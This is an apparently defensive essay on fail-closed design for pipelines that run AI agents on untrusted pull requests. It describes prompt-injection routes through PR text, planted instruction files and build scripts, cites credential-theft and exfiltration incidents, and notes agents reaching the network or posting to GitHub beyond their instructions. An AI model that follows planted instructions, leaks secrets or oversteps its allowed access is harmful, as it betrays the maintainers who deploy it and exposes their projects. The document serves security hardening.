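# Fail-closed design for pipelines that run AI agents on untrusted input

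## How these pipelines work and where they can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a shell or a file editor, and chooses how to use them. Many software projects now start agents automatically and run them unattended on material that strangers wrote, such as proposed code changes, bug reports, web pages and third-party packages. This material is untrusted input, which is any content that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered. An agent that reads it may follow instructions hidden in it, and the agent usually holds keys and permissions that the stranger lacks. In a fail-closed design, a run stops if one of its protections is missing, instead of going ahead without it. Two other practices support this design. An ordinary program fetches the material before the agent starts, and when the run ends, the pipeline destroys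 everything the agent could have altered.

The best-documented setting is GitHub, the code-hosting site, and GitHub Actions, its service for running jobs on build machines when something happens in a repository. Projects describe these jobs in workflow files, which can call ready-made components that AI companies publish for running their agents. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, searched GitHub's code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that reference Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that reference OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that reference Google's Gemini CLI Action. They conclude that thousands of public repositories run configurations like the ones they attacked. That may well be right, but the counts don't establish it, because the search also finds files for workflows that only a project's own members can trigger. As Daelman pointed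 out in *PromptPwnd*, written for the security firm Aikido, the Claude and Codex components run by default only for users with write permission. Maintainers can change a setting to let strangers trigger them, but the code search doesn't show how many have.

### One pull request, step by step

The maintainers of a small open-source library might set up an AI agent to review pull requests, which are proposals to merge edits into the project. A contributor with no rights in the project copies the repository (the copy is called a fork), edits some files and opens a pull request. A few minutes later, before any maintainer has looked at the proposal, the agent posts its review as a comment.

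Opening the pull request is an event that can start a workflow. The maintainers choose between two main triggers, and the trigger largely determines which credentials the run receives. Under `pull_request`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the merged version of the code, which the contributor controls. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* lists the resulting precautions: a read-only access token, no other secrets, and approval rules for runs from forks. Under `pull_request_target`, the workflow file comes from the project's own default branch, so GitHub gives the job access to the project's stored secrets and a token that can write to the repository.

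To call its model, a reviewing agent needs a key, which the project normally stores as one of those secrets. It also needs write access to post a comment. The restrictive trigger gives a stranger's pull request neither. Isbarov and colleagues therefore call `pull_request_target` the natural configuration for projects that want fully automatic review of outside contributions. GitHub, however, has scheduled a default block on the trigger in public repositories, with an exception for projects whose own policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

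The job then starts on a runner, the build machine. An ordinary, deterministic program called the orchestrator prepares the material, starts the agent, limits it and ends it. For the library, the orchestrator consists of the workflow file and the wrapper code of whichever component the maintainers use. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the security design of the company's Agentic Workflows product, describes the runner as a single trust domain by default. Keys sit in environment variables and configuration files, where every process on the machine can read them. This is convenient for a fixed script but much worse for a program whose next step depends on what it has just read.

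Next the orchestrator copies code onto the disk, usually with `actions/checkout`. By default, this component also writes the job's access token into the repository's local git settings, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. A one-line option turns this off. If the maintainers have not set it and the workflow checks out a contributor's version of the code, the contributor's untrusted files and the project's token end up in the same directory.

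The job may also restore a cache, a store of downloaded packages and build results that later runs can reuse. Because a cache outlives the run, it can carry an attack from a job with few privileges to a job with many. Until June 2026, some jobs that a stranger could trigger were able to write to the default branch's cache, so an attacker could poison an entry that a later, trusted job would load and run in an environment containing production secrets. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), those jobs can still read the cache, but an attempt to save to it now produces a warning and saves nothing. A workflow's author can opt out of the restriction.

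The agent starts only at this point. It receives the maintainers' prompt, often with the pull request's title and description pasted in. It has a shell, can read the files on disk, and can contact any server unless someone has restricted the network. Its program holds the model key. Google's Gemini CLI strips the key from the environment of the commands it launches, but the parent process still has it. The agent reads the change, may run the tests, and posts its review with the write token. In some configurations it can also trigger further workflows.

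An attempt is one start of the agent on a task, so a retry is a new attempt. An attempt's workspace is everything it can write to: files, caches, processes, memory stores and temporary credentials. If the runner is a machine the project hosts and reuses, much of that workspace may still be there when the next stranger's pull request arrives. GitHub advises maintainers not to reuse self-hosted runners across runs.

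### Three routes for a stranger's text

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its operator. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as part of a database command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) attributes the problem to how language models receive input. Text from every source ends up in one sequence of tokens, and a model cannot reliably use an instruction's origin to decide how much weight to give it. Models are also non-deterministic, so an agent that ignored a planted instruction yesterday may follow it today.

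The library's contributor can plant such an instruction in the task text by writing it into the title or description of the pull request. If the workflow file pastes those fields into the prompt, the agent reads them along with the maintainers' words. Leaving them out of the prompt gives only limited protection, because an agent with the right tools can fetch them itself. Daelman reports that when a maintainer had opened the Claude component to all users, Aikido's testers could almost always extract a privileged token, even where the agent had fetched the hostile text itself.

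An attacker can also use instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, which an agent program loads from a repository as operator guidance. Projects use them to give the agent information such as coding conventions or how to run the tests. The program looks for these files in whatever code is on the disk, so if that is the contributor's version, the contributor can add or rewrite one. The planted text then reaches the model with the operator's authority, before the agent reads the change under review. In experiments by Isbarov and colleagues, several models that ignored an instruction in a pull request's description followed the same instruction when it came from an instruction file. Training a model to distrust descriptions does not close this channel, because the agent program, not the model, labels the file as trusted.

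An attacker whose code runs during a build or install doesn't need to fool the model. A test command executes the build script in the checked-out directory, and installing packages can run scripts that come with them. If the directory holds the contributor's version, the contributor's commands run with all the access the job has. GitHub's documentation calls this pattern a "pwn request" and traces several supply-chain compromises to it. The pattern is harder to rule out when the job includes an agent with a shell, because the agent may decide to run the tests even if the maintainers never wrote a build step.

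An attack can also combine the last two routes. Rapid7 records a flaw in the Claude component that let an attacker run code on the build machine through a pull request containing a settings file that lists extra tools for the agent to start. Version 1.0.74 fixed this by restoring such files from the project's own branch.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent that follows an attacker's instruction can leak private data only if it can also read that data and send it out. Willison argued in June 2025 that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. He advises avoiding the combination altogether. He is scornful of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways and needs only one to work.

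The reviewing agent has all three. Its private data is mostly the credentials on the runner, since the code is public. According to GitHub, an injected agent with shell tools can search configuration files, login keys, process state and logs for secrets, and upload them to the web or encode them in an issue or a comment. Microsoft (2026) reported a similar exposure of workflow secrets in the Claude component.

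Of the three, the maintainers cannot remove untrusted content, because reading it is the agent's job. They can restrict outward communication with an egress allowlist, which blocks connections to all network destinations except those listed. That stops an upload to an attacker's server, but the agent can still leak data through the review comment, which is public and which the service exists to produce. So the maintainers mostly have to protect the private data, by keeping credentials out of the agent's reach and having another program use them on its behalf. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, for example, keep the model key in a separate proxy. The agent can only propose comments or other changes, and a later stage filters the proposals before anything appears in the repository. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026),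 these protections do not cover workflows that grant write permissions directly or add custom jobs.

Willison's test covers data theft, so a pipeline can pass it and still fail in other ways. For example, an instruction file can make the reviewer ignore a certain class of bug and approve a change that contains a vulnerability. This attack involves no secrets or unusual network traffic, so taking credentials away from the agent does not prevent it.

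### Failing closed and failing open

To fail closed is to stop or deny when a safeguard is missing, broken or in an unknown state. In many gas boilers, for example, a flame sensor holds the fuel valve open only while it detects a flame. The valve shuts if the flame goes out, the sensor breaks or its wire comes loose. The unknown state matters most for design, because the valve must shut whenever evidence of safety stops, even if there is no evidence of danger.

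A system fails open if it carries on without a safeguard when that safeguard stops working. This is sometimes the right choice. For example, a fire door with an electric lock on an escape route should unlock when the power fails, because trapping people in a fire is much worse than temporarily losing protection against intruders.

The choice between failing open and failing closed depends on which mistake does more harm. If the library's review service does not run, a contributor waits longer and a maintainer reads the change by hand. If it runs without its protections, an attacker may steal a token that can be used to rewrite the project's code. Failing closed looks clearly better here, provided the merge process does not treat a missing review as a passed one. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the review by stopping the service.

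GitHub has recently built both behaviours into its platform. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of `actions/checkout` that by default refuses to fetch a fork's code under `pull_request_target`. Maintainers who still want that code must set an option with "unsafe" in its name. The planned block on the trigger itself began in an evaluation mode, in which GitHub issues a warning and lets the run continue. This mode temporarily fails open so that maintainers can find out which of their workflows the block would break.

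Three design choices carry the idea through a whole run of the review service.

Before launching the agent, the orchestrator fetches and prepares the material in a trusted pre-step, using code that the attacker cannot change. For the library, the orchestrator would download the description and the changed lines, leave out any instruction files that the contributor supplied, and give the agent the resulting bundle. The agent then needs neither a GitHub token nor an open network connection to collect its input. The pre-step reduces what an injected agent can reach and closes some routes for injection, but the changed lines can still contain a prompt injection.

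At launch, a check called the launch gate decides whether the agent may start, based on the state of the safeguards. A safeguard is any protection the run depends on, such as an egress allowlist, the absence of credentials, or a sandbox, which is an enforced boundary on the files, processes and network that a program can reach. Suppose the sandbox software fails to load on the library's runner. A gate that fails closed leaves the pull request for a human, and it does the same if it cannot determine whether the sandbox loaded. A gate that fails open starts the agent without the sandbox, perhaps leaving a log entry that nobody reads. The gate can only check that the sandbox is in place at launch, and the sandbox has to contain the agent after that.

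After each attempt, teardown destroys the workspace so that the next attempt starts from a known clean state. Otherwise, a hostile pull request might leave behind an altered package in a cache, a running background process, or a note in the agent's memory store, and any of these could affect the review of an honest contributor's change the next day. Teardown must also follow failed and interrupted attempts, since an attacker may be able to cause them. It cannot remove a token that the agent has already posted in a comment, but if the token was a temporary credential, teardown revokes it so that the posted copy no longer works.

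## The argument from security principles

The reasoning behind these design choices is older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing the mechanisms that control who may read or change information on a shared computer. A system is secure only if it prevents every unauthorized use, and nobody can confirm this by watching it work. Ordinary users don't look for ways around the controls, so a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time while the system appears to run well. The principles tend to reduce the number of such flaws and the harm each can do. Saltzer and Schroeder offered them as warnings that part of a design needs a second look, not as absolute rules.

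### Three principles from 1975

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule explicitly grants it. The main argument for this is that people are more likely to notice a missing permission than a missing prohibition. Suppose the library's maintainers list the network destinations that the reviewing agent may contact, and forget one. A legitimate run fails, someone complains, and a maintainer adds the missing entry. If they instead list the forbidden destinations and forget one, every legitimate run still works, so the first person to find the gap may be an attacker.

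The same asymmetry applies to the launch gate. If the gate starts the agent only after confirming that the sandbox is up, most bugs in it will block runs that should have gone ahead, and waiting contributors will notice. If it instead starts the agent unless it detects a problem, most bugs will let the agent run unprotected, which is hard to notice because the reviews will look normal.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the result may have changed. For the review service, this implies checking the sandbox again before every attempt, including retries, because a software update may have removed it since the last check.

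Start-up is easy to overlook when securing an agent. Anthropic's account of its own agent security, *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), describes three vulnerabilities in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a settings file from a newly copied repository as it started and ran a command that an attacker had put there, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by having Claude Code read such files only after asking that question.

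Least privilege means giving each program and user only the privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from any one mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The reviewing agent needs neither the token used to post the comment nor the model's API key. In both Anthropic's deployment guide for its agents and GitHub's design, a proxy outside the agent's environment holds the API key.

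### The same ideas as formal controls

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of security requirements called controls. Many controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in. Three of the controls apply directly to the review service.

Fail in Known State (SC-24) requires an organization to specify which failures the control covers, what state the system must enter when they happen, and what information it must preserve. The library's maintainers might decide that if the sandbox does not load, the pull request goes into a queue for human review, with a record of which check failed. NIST wants that record because it makes restarting easier. A run that crashes halfway and leaves a live token on the machine would not meet the control, even if nobody ever found the token.

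Fail Secure (SC-7(18)) covers devices that guard a boundary, such as firewalls and gateways. When one breaks, the failure must not let information out. If the proxy enforcing the reviewing agent's egress allowlist crashes, the agent should therefore lose its connection altogether. Anthropic describes a container (an isolated environment for running programs) that has no network access of its own and reaches the outside only through a socket to a proxy on the host machine, so nothing gets out if the proxy crashes. A weaker arrangement leaves the ordinary network connection in place and relies on an environment variable to direct programs' traffic to the proxy. Some programs ignore the variable and connect directly, so the allowlist fails open for them even while the proxy is working.

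Non-Persistence (SI-14) requires components that start in a known state and end after a session or at set intervals. Its advantage, according to NIST, is that an organization doesn't first have to work out whether someone has broken in, which is often difficult. NIST had patient, sophisticated attackers in mind, but the advantage seems to apply equally to a small project that accepts files from anyone, since its maintainers are even less likely to notice a compromise.

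The catalogue's entry on secure defaults also comes close to defining a launch gate. Under that entry, a system that fails to complete its start-up either performs the requested operation with secure defaults or does not perform it. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software flaws, includes failing open as weakness number 636.

These controls come from release 5.1 of the NIST catalogue and do not mention AI agents. The catalogue has since reached release 5.2.0, according to *System and Communications Protection*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorizes cloud services. Anthropic's deployment guide applies the older ideas to agents. It recommends keeping sensitive resources outside the boundary that contains the agent, restricting the agent to what its task needs, layering several controls, and using an in-memory workspace that disappears when the container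 stops. Government bodies have started to address agents too. For governance and monitoring, Anthropic refers readers to a NIST project on agent identity and authorization, and to guidance on adopting agents from six agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre with its American and British counterparts.

### Why a model's resistance is not a boundary

A deterministic boundary allows or blocks a given request the same way every time. If the agent's container has no route to an attacker's server, an upload to that server fails, however persuasive the planted text is. A model resists prompt injection only with some probability, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again.

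In May 2026, Anthropic reported results for its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time. With 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the text based on earlier failures, the success rate rose to around 5 to 6%. These results are evidence against relying on the model alone. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, so there is little reason to suspect that it overstated how often attacks succeeded.

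The second figure is roughly what repeated attempts would produce. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The reported figure is lower, but rounding could explain the gap, since a rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1% and gives 5.8%. So an attacker may be able to succeed just by trying many times.

Attackers of the library can persist in several ways. They can open many pull requests, though maintainers would probably notice. They can benefit from an orchestrator that automatically retries failed runs. Most worryingly, they can rehearse, because the library's workflow file and the component that runs the agent are both public. An attacker can copy the setup, pay for a model key, and test in private until some wording works fairly reliably. The 0.1% figure would then be far too low for the one pull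 request that the maintainers see. An attacker who doesn't care which project is compromised can instead send the same text to 1,000 projects. At 0.1% each, that yields one success on average, and at least one about 63% of the time if the outcomes are independent.

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a related idea, the work factor, which compares the effort needed to defeat a protection with the attacker's resources. They thought it applied imperfectly to computers. One can count the guesses needed to find a short password, but many computer protections can't be defeated by systematic guessing, so an attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or find a programming error. A model's resistance to attack is more like a short password than a missing network route, because repeated attempts can defeat it.

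The success rate also depends heavily on where the text comes from. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step had the agent read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and the agent completed the theft 24 times. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on what the user intends, and here the user had typed the instruction. A low success rate for text in a web page or a pull request description may therefore not help the maintainers much in estimating the risk from instruction files, which also carry the operator's authority.

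Human approval can become less reliable when people are asked for it often. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before writing files, running commands or using the network, and they approved about 93% of the requests. That rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the requests were presumably harmless. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the requests piled up. It responded with a sandbox that let the agent work freely inside a boundary, which cut the number of requests by 84%. The review service runs before any maintainer has looked at the pull request, so it can't rely on human approval at all.

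Another program can make the decision in the person's place, but if that program is also a model, it will have an error rate too. Anthropic's automatic approval mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent exceeds what the user wanted. Anthropic presents this mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. It generally advises containing the agent through its environment first, then steering its behaviour through the model.

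### The arithmetic of layers

Designers stack protections because each one is imperfect, as GitHub does in the three-layer design of its Agentic Workflows. Suppose the library relies on the model's resistance to injection, a sandbox that keeps the agent away from files containing secrets, and an egress allowlist. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks would get past all three.

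Independence is a strong assumption here. Anthropic's lightweight sandbox tool, for example, enforces both the file and the network restrictions, so if it fails to install on the runner and the pipeline continues anyway, both protections are lost. Suppose this happens in 5% of runs, leaving only the model's resistance, and 10% of attacks in those runs succeed. The overall attack success rate is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. That is six times the original 0.1%, and the faulty runs account for more than four-fifths of it.

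Adding another layer of the same kind barely helps, because it only makes runs without the fault safer, and nearly all the risk comes from runs with it. A fourth layer that also misses 10%, and that the same fault also disables, lowers the total only to about 0.5%. A launch gate that catches nine out of ten faulty runs and refuses to start them lowers the total to about 0.15%, because it targets the shared cause.

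| Protection in place | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Three layers that fail independently | 0.1% |
| A shared fault removes two of them in 5% of runs | 0.6% |
| The same fault, with a fourth layer that it also removes | 0.5% |
| The same fault, with a gate that stops 90% of faulty runs | 0.15% |
| An attacker can cause the fault at will | 10% |

The last row should worry a designer most. The 5% figure assumes that the fault happens by chance, as when a download times out. An attacker may be able to cause it, for instance with a pull request large enough to exhaust the disk before the sandbox loads. If the pipeline fails open, the attacker then faces one layer in every run. With a gate that reliably fails closed, the same attack only causes the review to be refused.

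The model is crude in that a sandbox doesn't miss a random tenth of attacks, as a classifier might. It blocks some routes completely and leaves others open. Attackers will look for a route that all the layers leave open, and the review comment is an obvious candidate. A gate doesn't stop attacks through such a route, because every safeguard is present and working as designed.

### Objections

More layers mean more parts that can break, and the extra protection may not be real. NIST warns that when layers are similar, the added safety "may be illusory", since an adversary can defeat them one after another with the same method. It recommends mechanisms that differ significantly, but cautions that variety adds complexity, which can lead to configuration mistakes. One layer can also interfere with another. When Anthropic put Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine,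 the isolation also shut out the security software that business customers use to watch for intrusions.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the parts a team builds itself deserve the most suspicion. The standard isolation tools held up across its products, while a custom proxy failed. Cowork's allowlist permitted traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needed to work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's account key, and the agent used the key to upload a user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. A flaw in a deterministic boundary lets the same attack through every time, but a correct fix blocks it just as reliably. Anthropic fixed this flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

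A launch gate is usually custom code too, so this objection is a serious one. The best reply is to keep the gate very small. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended simple mechanisms because people can inspect them line by line, and a program that runs a few checks and returns yes or no is about as easy to inspect as security software gets. It also errs towards blocking the launch, provided that anything other than a clear yes counts as no. By my reading of the arithmetic, this makes a gate more worthwhile than another filter, but only if it tests whether the safeguards work. A gate that only reads a setting for whether the sandbox is on can return a clear yes when the sandbox isn't working.

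Stopping can also harm security. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denying people the use of a system as a security violation, alongside theft and tampering, and an attacker who can break a safeguard can use a strict gate to halt reviews. Refusing outright isn't always the only safe response. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any failure during the machine's start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside, so the agent could still talk to the user and help diagnose the fault. The company judges that the change reduced security only slightly. NIST allows this kind of reduced service as long as the system keeps enforcing its security policy. The library could similarly fall back on a model with no tools, which reads the change and drafts comments for a maintainer.

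A boundary can't stop a hijacked reviewer from approving a vulnerable change. Filtering the output helps only a little, because a false "no problems found" looks the same as a true one. Separation of privilege, another of the 1975 principles, addresses this by requiring two independent keys for a sensitive action. If a maintainer must also approve every merge, a corrupted review cannot change the project's code by itself. It can still mislead the maintainer, who may read less carefully after seeing a favourable review.

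## Fetching and preparing content before the agent starts

An agent that fetches its own content needs a token, network access and tools, and an attacker who can steer the agent can use all three. In a trusted pre-step, the orchestrator fetches and checks the content instead, then puts the files in a folder for the agent. The order of these steps matters because a check is useless if the content can change afterward or has already run.

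### Fixing what the agent will read

The orchestrator first replaces the name of the contributor's branch with a commit hash. The contributor can push new code to the branch at any time, so the name may refer to one version during a check and another afterward. Git computes a commit hash from a version's files and history, so the hash always refers to the same content. GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, flags workflows that rely on the branch name instead. In its example, an attacker submits harmless code, waits until a maintainer approves the run or adds a "safe to test" label, and then replaces the code before the workflow downloads it.

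Nobody approves the library's reviews in advance, but the code can still change between review and merge. If the review comment names the commit it covers, a maintainer can see whether the contributor has pushed anything since.

Titles, descriptions and comments have no hash, and their writers can edit them. However, GitHub sends a record of the event with each trigger, and for a pull request this record contains the commit hash, title and description as they were at that moment. An orchestrator that works only from this record gets a consistent set. If it looks up the text again later, the text may have changed.

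*How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, written by Jha for the security company CodeAnt AI, describes an attack on such a lookup. The Claude component leaves out comments written after the event that authorized a run. For runs started by adding a label, it took the time of that event from the newest use of the same label in the issue's live history, no matter who had added it. Collaborators with GitHub's "triage" role can manage labels but cannot write code or start the agent.

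In Jha's test, a maintainer added the label at 10:01. A triage collaborator posted a comment at 10:02, then removed and re-added the label at 10:03. The maintainer's run used 10:03 as its cutoff, so it included the comment. The comment contained only a value of the kind that the maintainer's task told the agent to copy into a file, and no instruction. The agent copied the value, then committed and pushed the file. Without the second labelling, the component excluded the comment and the agent wrote nothing.

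Jha reports that Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, and that on 24 August 2026 there was no confirmed fix. His main recommendation is to carry the identity of one event through authorization, collection and execution. The orchestrator should stop if it has to search a live history and more than one event could match.

### Downloading without running anything

The orchestrator then downloads the commit with a credential that the agent never sees and so cannot leak. The library is public, so a token with read access is enough, and it is needed mainly to avoid GitHub's low limits on anonymous requests. The download is best run as a separate job, because GitHub's hosted service gives each job a new machine and the token is gone before the agent's job begins. If the download and the agent share a job, the maintainers must also stop `actions/checkout` from saving the token in the repository's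 settings.

In June 2026, GitHub made `actions/checkout` refuse fork code. The change was due to reach older major versions in July, but maintainers who pinned an exact release have to upgrade it themselves. The refusal also doesn't cover workflows that fetch the fork's code with Git commands, start from another trigger such as a comment, or check out an unrelated third-party repository. GitHub doesn't protect a pre-step that downloads code in one of these ways, so the step's safety depends entirely on how it handles the files.

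GitHub's rule for such workflows is to inspect the contributor's code only as data and never execute it. Downloading the files doesn't normally run them, but a later command in the same folder might, even if it doesn't look like a build. Some tools run code from a configuration file they find in the current folder. By default, `actions/checkout` writes to the folder where later commands usually run, so the pre-step should put the files somewhere else.

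Git can run programs during a checkout through hooks and filters. Hooks are scripts that Git runs at certain points. An ordinary download of a repository doesn't include them, but they do arrive if the orchestrator unpacks an archive containing a `.git` folder. Filters are programs that convert files as Git writes them to disk. A contributor can't define a new filter through committed files, but can select one already set up on the machine, and the common filter for large files may then contact a server that the contributor named. The pre-step avoids both problems if it reads file contents directly from Git's storage or through GitHub's API instead of doing a checkout.

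The pre-step should also cap the number of files that enter the folder, the size of each, and their total size after unpacking, because a small compressed archive can unpack into enough data to fill a disk. If a pull request exceeds a cap, the pre-step should refuse it and leave it to a maintainer. Trimming the excess would be risky for a review service, because a contributor could pad a change so that the harmful part was trimmed and not reviewed.

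A repository can also contain symbolic links, which redirect to another path. If the contributor adds a link that looks like a documentation page but points to a credentials file on the build machine, any program that opens the page reads the credentials. A link can also redirect a write and make the orchestrator overwrite a file outside the folder. A file name in an archive can do the same if it contains `../`, which refers to the parent folder. Git marks links and nested repositories in its file listing, so the orchestrator can reject them before it writes anything to disk. It should also check that every remaining path leads to a location inside the folder.

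### Handing the folder to the agent

The pre-step has to handle instruction files separately, because the agent program would otherwise load the contributor's version as operator guidance. It either removes them or takes them from the base branch, the project's own branch that the pull request would change. According to OSV.dev, a public database of software vulnerabilities, the fixed version of the Claude component restores the `.claude` folder and the `.mcp.json` file from the base branch before the agent program runs.

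A list of known file names fails open when an agent program starts reading a file that isn't on the list yet. The library can avoid needing a list by starting the agent in a copy of the base branch, with the contributor's changes next to it in a single text file. The agent can still review a proposed edit to `CLAUDE.md`, but the agent program won't load the edit unless something applies it.

Next, the pre-step writes a manifest that lists every file with its size and hash, along with the commit hash and the prompt version. The manifest belongs somewhere the agent can't write. Just before launch, the orchestrator recomputes the hashes and stops if any differ. This catches files that another process altered or that came from an old cache, but a matching hash doesn't show that the content is safe. After an incident, investigators can use the manifest to establish exactly what the agent was given.

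The orchestrator no longer needs its privileges, so it discards the token and starts the agent in a container that can read the folder and has no network route except to the model. Up to this point, no language model has read the contributor's text and none of the contributor's code has run, so neither the model nor the code ever had access to the token.

The text itself should reach the agent as files with fixed names. The template syntax in GitHub's workflow files can insert a value, such as a pull request's title, directly into a shell command. GitHub inserts the value before the shell interprets the command, so shell syntax in a title can run as a command, with no AI involved. According to Microsoft, AI workflows from different vendors share a similar pattern of putting event text into the model's prompt and acting on the model's output.

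If the orchestrator writes the title to a file and the maintainers write the whole prompt themselves, the shell attack no longer works. Prompt injection becomes only slightly harder, since the agent still reads the file. File names need the same care as titles, because the contributor chooses them and a command may parse a name that starts with a dash as an option.

### Separate jobs in GitHub Agentic Workflows

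GitHub Agentic Workflows is a product with much of this procedure built in. Maintainers describe a task in a text file, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow and rejects some unsafe settings. GitHub's *Security Architecture* divides the protections into three layers.

The substrate layer consists of the virtual machine, the container software and three trusted containers, which hold a firewall, a proxy for requests to the model, and a gateway to the agent's other tools. The substrate keeps components out of each other's memory and controls their communication, even if an attacker's code is running in the agent's container. The configuration layer determines which components load, which can communicate, and which tokens each receives. The planning layer splits a run into stages and fixes what data may pass between them. GitHub acknowledges that if the substrate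 fails, for instance because of a flaw in the firewall or the operating system's kernel, the protections above it may fail too. The planning layer also cannot compensate for a token that the configuration gave to the wrong container.

A run begins with a pre-activation job, which checks the role of whoever triggered the run and skips all other jobs if the check fails. An activation job then cleans the titles, descriptions and comments. It strips control characters, normalizes look-alike letters, disables mentions that would notify people, removes links to domains outside an approved list, and truncates text at 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines. The agent's job checks out the repository and starts the agent, with read-only permissions, only after this cleaning.

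The cleaning gives the model limited protection. For example, it turns a hidden HTML comment into visible text in parentheses. A person reading the saved prompt is more likely to notice that text, but the model still reads the same words. GitHub lists only titles, descriptions and comments as inputs to the cleaning, so instructions in the code itself would reach the agent unchanged.

GitHub set out to give agents no access to secrets. It keeps the model key in the proxy and the credentials for other tools in the gateway. This goal was hard to reconcile with coding work, which needs compilers and other programs. Installing them again inside the agent's container would have meant opening the firewall to more destinations, so GitHub lets the agent read the host machine's file system, with empty temporary folders covering selected paths. The proxy keeps the key hidden, but GitHub warns against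 relying on it to authenticate callers inside the agent's container. An attacker's code running there could presumably send requests to the model at the project's expense.

The agent can read from GitHub while it runs, but it can only propose changes. Separate components store the proposals until the agent exits. Deterministic filters then check the proposals against limits on the kind and number of changes, such as at most three new pull requests, and remove secrets and unwanted links. Saved files are searched for the exact values of secrets, so the search would probably miss a key that the agent had encoded.

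In a separate job, a second AI agent checks the proposals for leaked secrets and malicious code. The jobs with write permission start only if this agent finishes and returns a verdict of "safe". By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, and it reads output that the first agent produced from hostile input. An attacker may therefore be able to fool both, so the deterministic limits on what a proposal can do still matter.

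The product's defaults are too strict for the library's purpose. In public repositories, the gateway shows the agent only content written by owners, members and collaborators. This suits a workflow that updates documentation, but the library's reviewer is meant to read what strangers submit. To use the product for outside contributions, the maintainers would have to lower the gateway's threshold and relax the role check. They would then rely mostly on the isolation and the vetting of writes for protection.

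### Network access only during setup

An agent that looks for vulnerabilities works better if it can compile a program and try an attack on it, which requires an installed, working copy as well as files to read. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) describes how to prepare this copy and comes with a reference harness, which is a sample orchestrator for such agents.

During setup, the sandbox has network access. The operator downloads the dependencies, builds the target, installs tools and runs the existing tests to confirm that everything works. The operator then takes a snapshot and removes network access. In the attack phase, agents search for vulnerabilities and can send traffic only to the model, through a local proxy. Every run loads the same snapshot, so one agent's changes don't carry over to the next run.

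Two incidents Anthropic reports show why network access has to be blocked technically, not just ruled out in the prompt. One team told the model that it had no network access when it did, and the model found that it could fetch from GitHub. Another team saw an agent reply to a GitHub issue in the middle of a scan. Anthropic describes neither action as malicious.

Preparing the content in advance can also make the results more accurate. A third team's agent downloaded an older version of a library, which the team didn't use in production, and reported a vulnerability that came from that version. An engineer found the mistake by reading the transcript. The team now builds its containers with dependencies pinned to the production versions. Anthropic recommends pinning the code, dependencies, base image and build commands, and keeping local copies so that the build needs no network.

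OpenAI's Codex cloud, which runs coding agents in containers, also separates preparation from the agent's work. As OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains, Codex checks out the repository and runs a setup script with internet access, then applies the network settings for the agent phase and starts the agent. Setup scripts can use secrets, which Codex removes before the agent phase. The agent's internet access is off by default, but users can turn it on and restrict it by domain and type of request, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a setup script for Claude Code's cloud sessions that also runs before the agent starts.

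Codex removes secrets before the agent starts, but ordinary environment variables remain while it runs, so the agent has access to any key stored as a variable. A setup script can also leave a copy of a secret on disk, for example when logging in to a private package registry saves a token in a settings file. Removing the original secret doesn't delete that copy, so the script has to delete it.

OpenAI's hosted service for developers who build their own agents prepares packages and input files, then runs any setup commands. If a command reports failure, the agent doesn't start. A developer could use such a command to check the files against the manifest.

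### Building a project that a stranger wrote

A setup phase protects the agent's work from the network, but not the setup itself, which often runs the project's own code. GitHub's scanner documentation gives the example of `npm install`, a standard command for JavaScript projects, which runs scripts listed in the pull request's `package.json`. If setup has network access and secrets, the contributor's script can send the secrets out before the agent phase begins.

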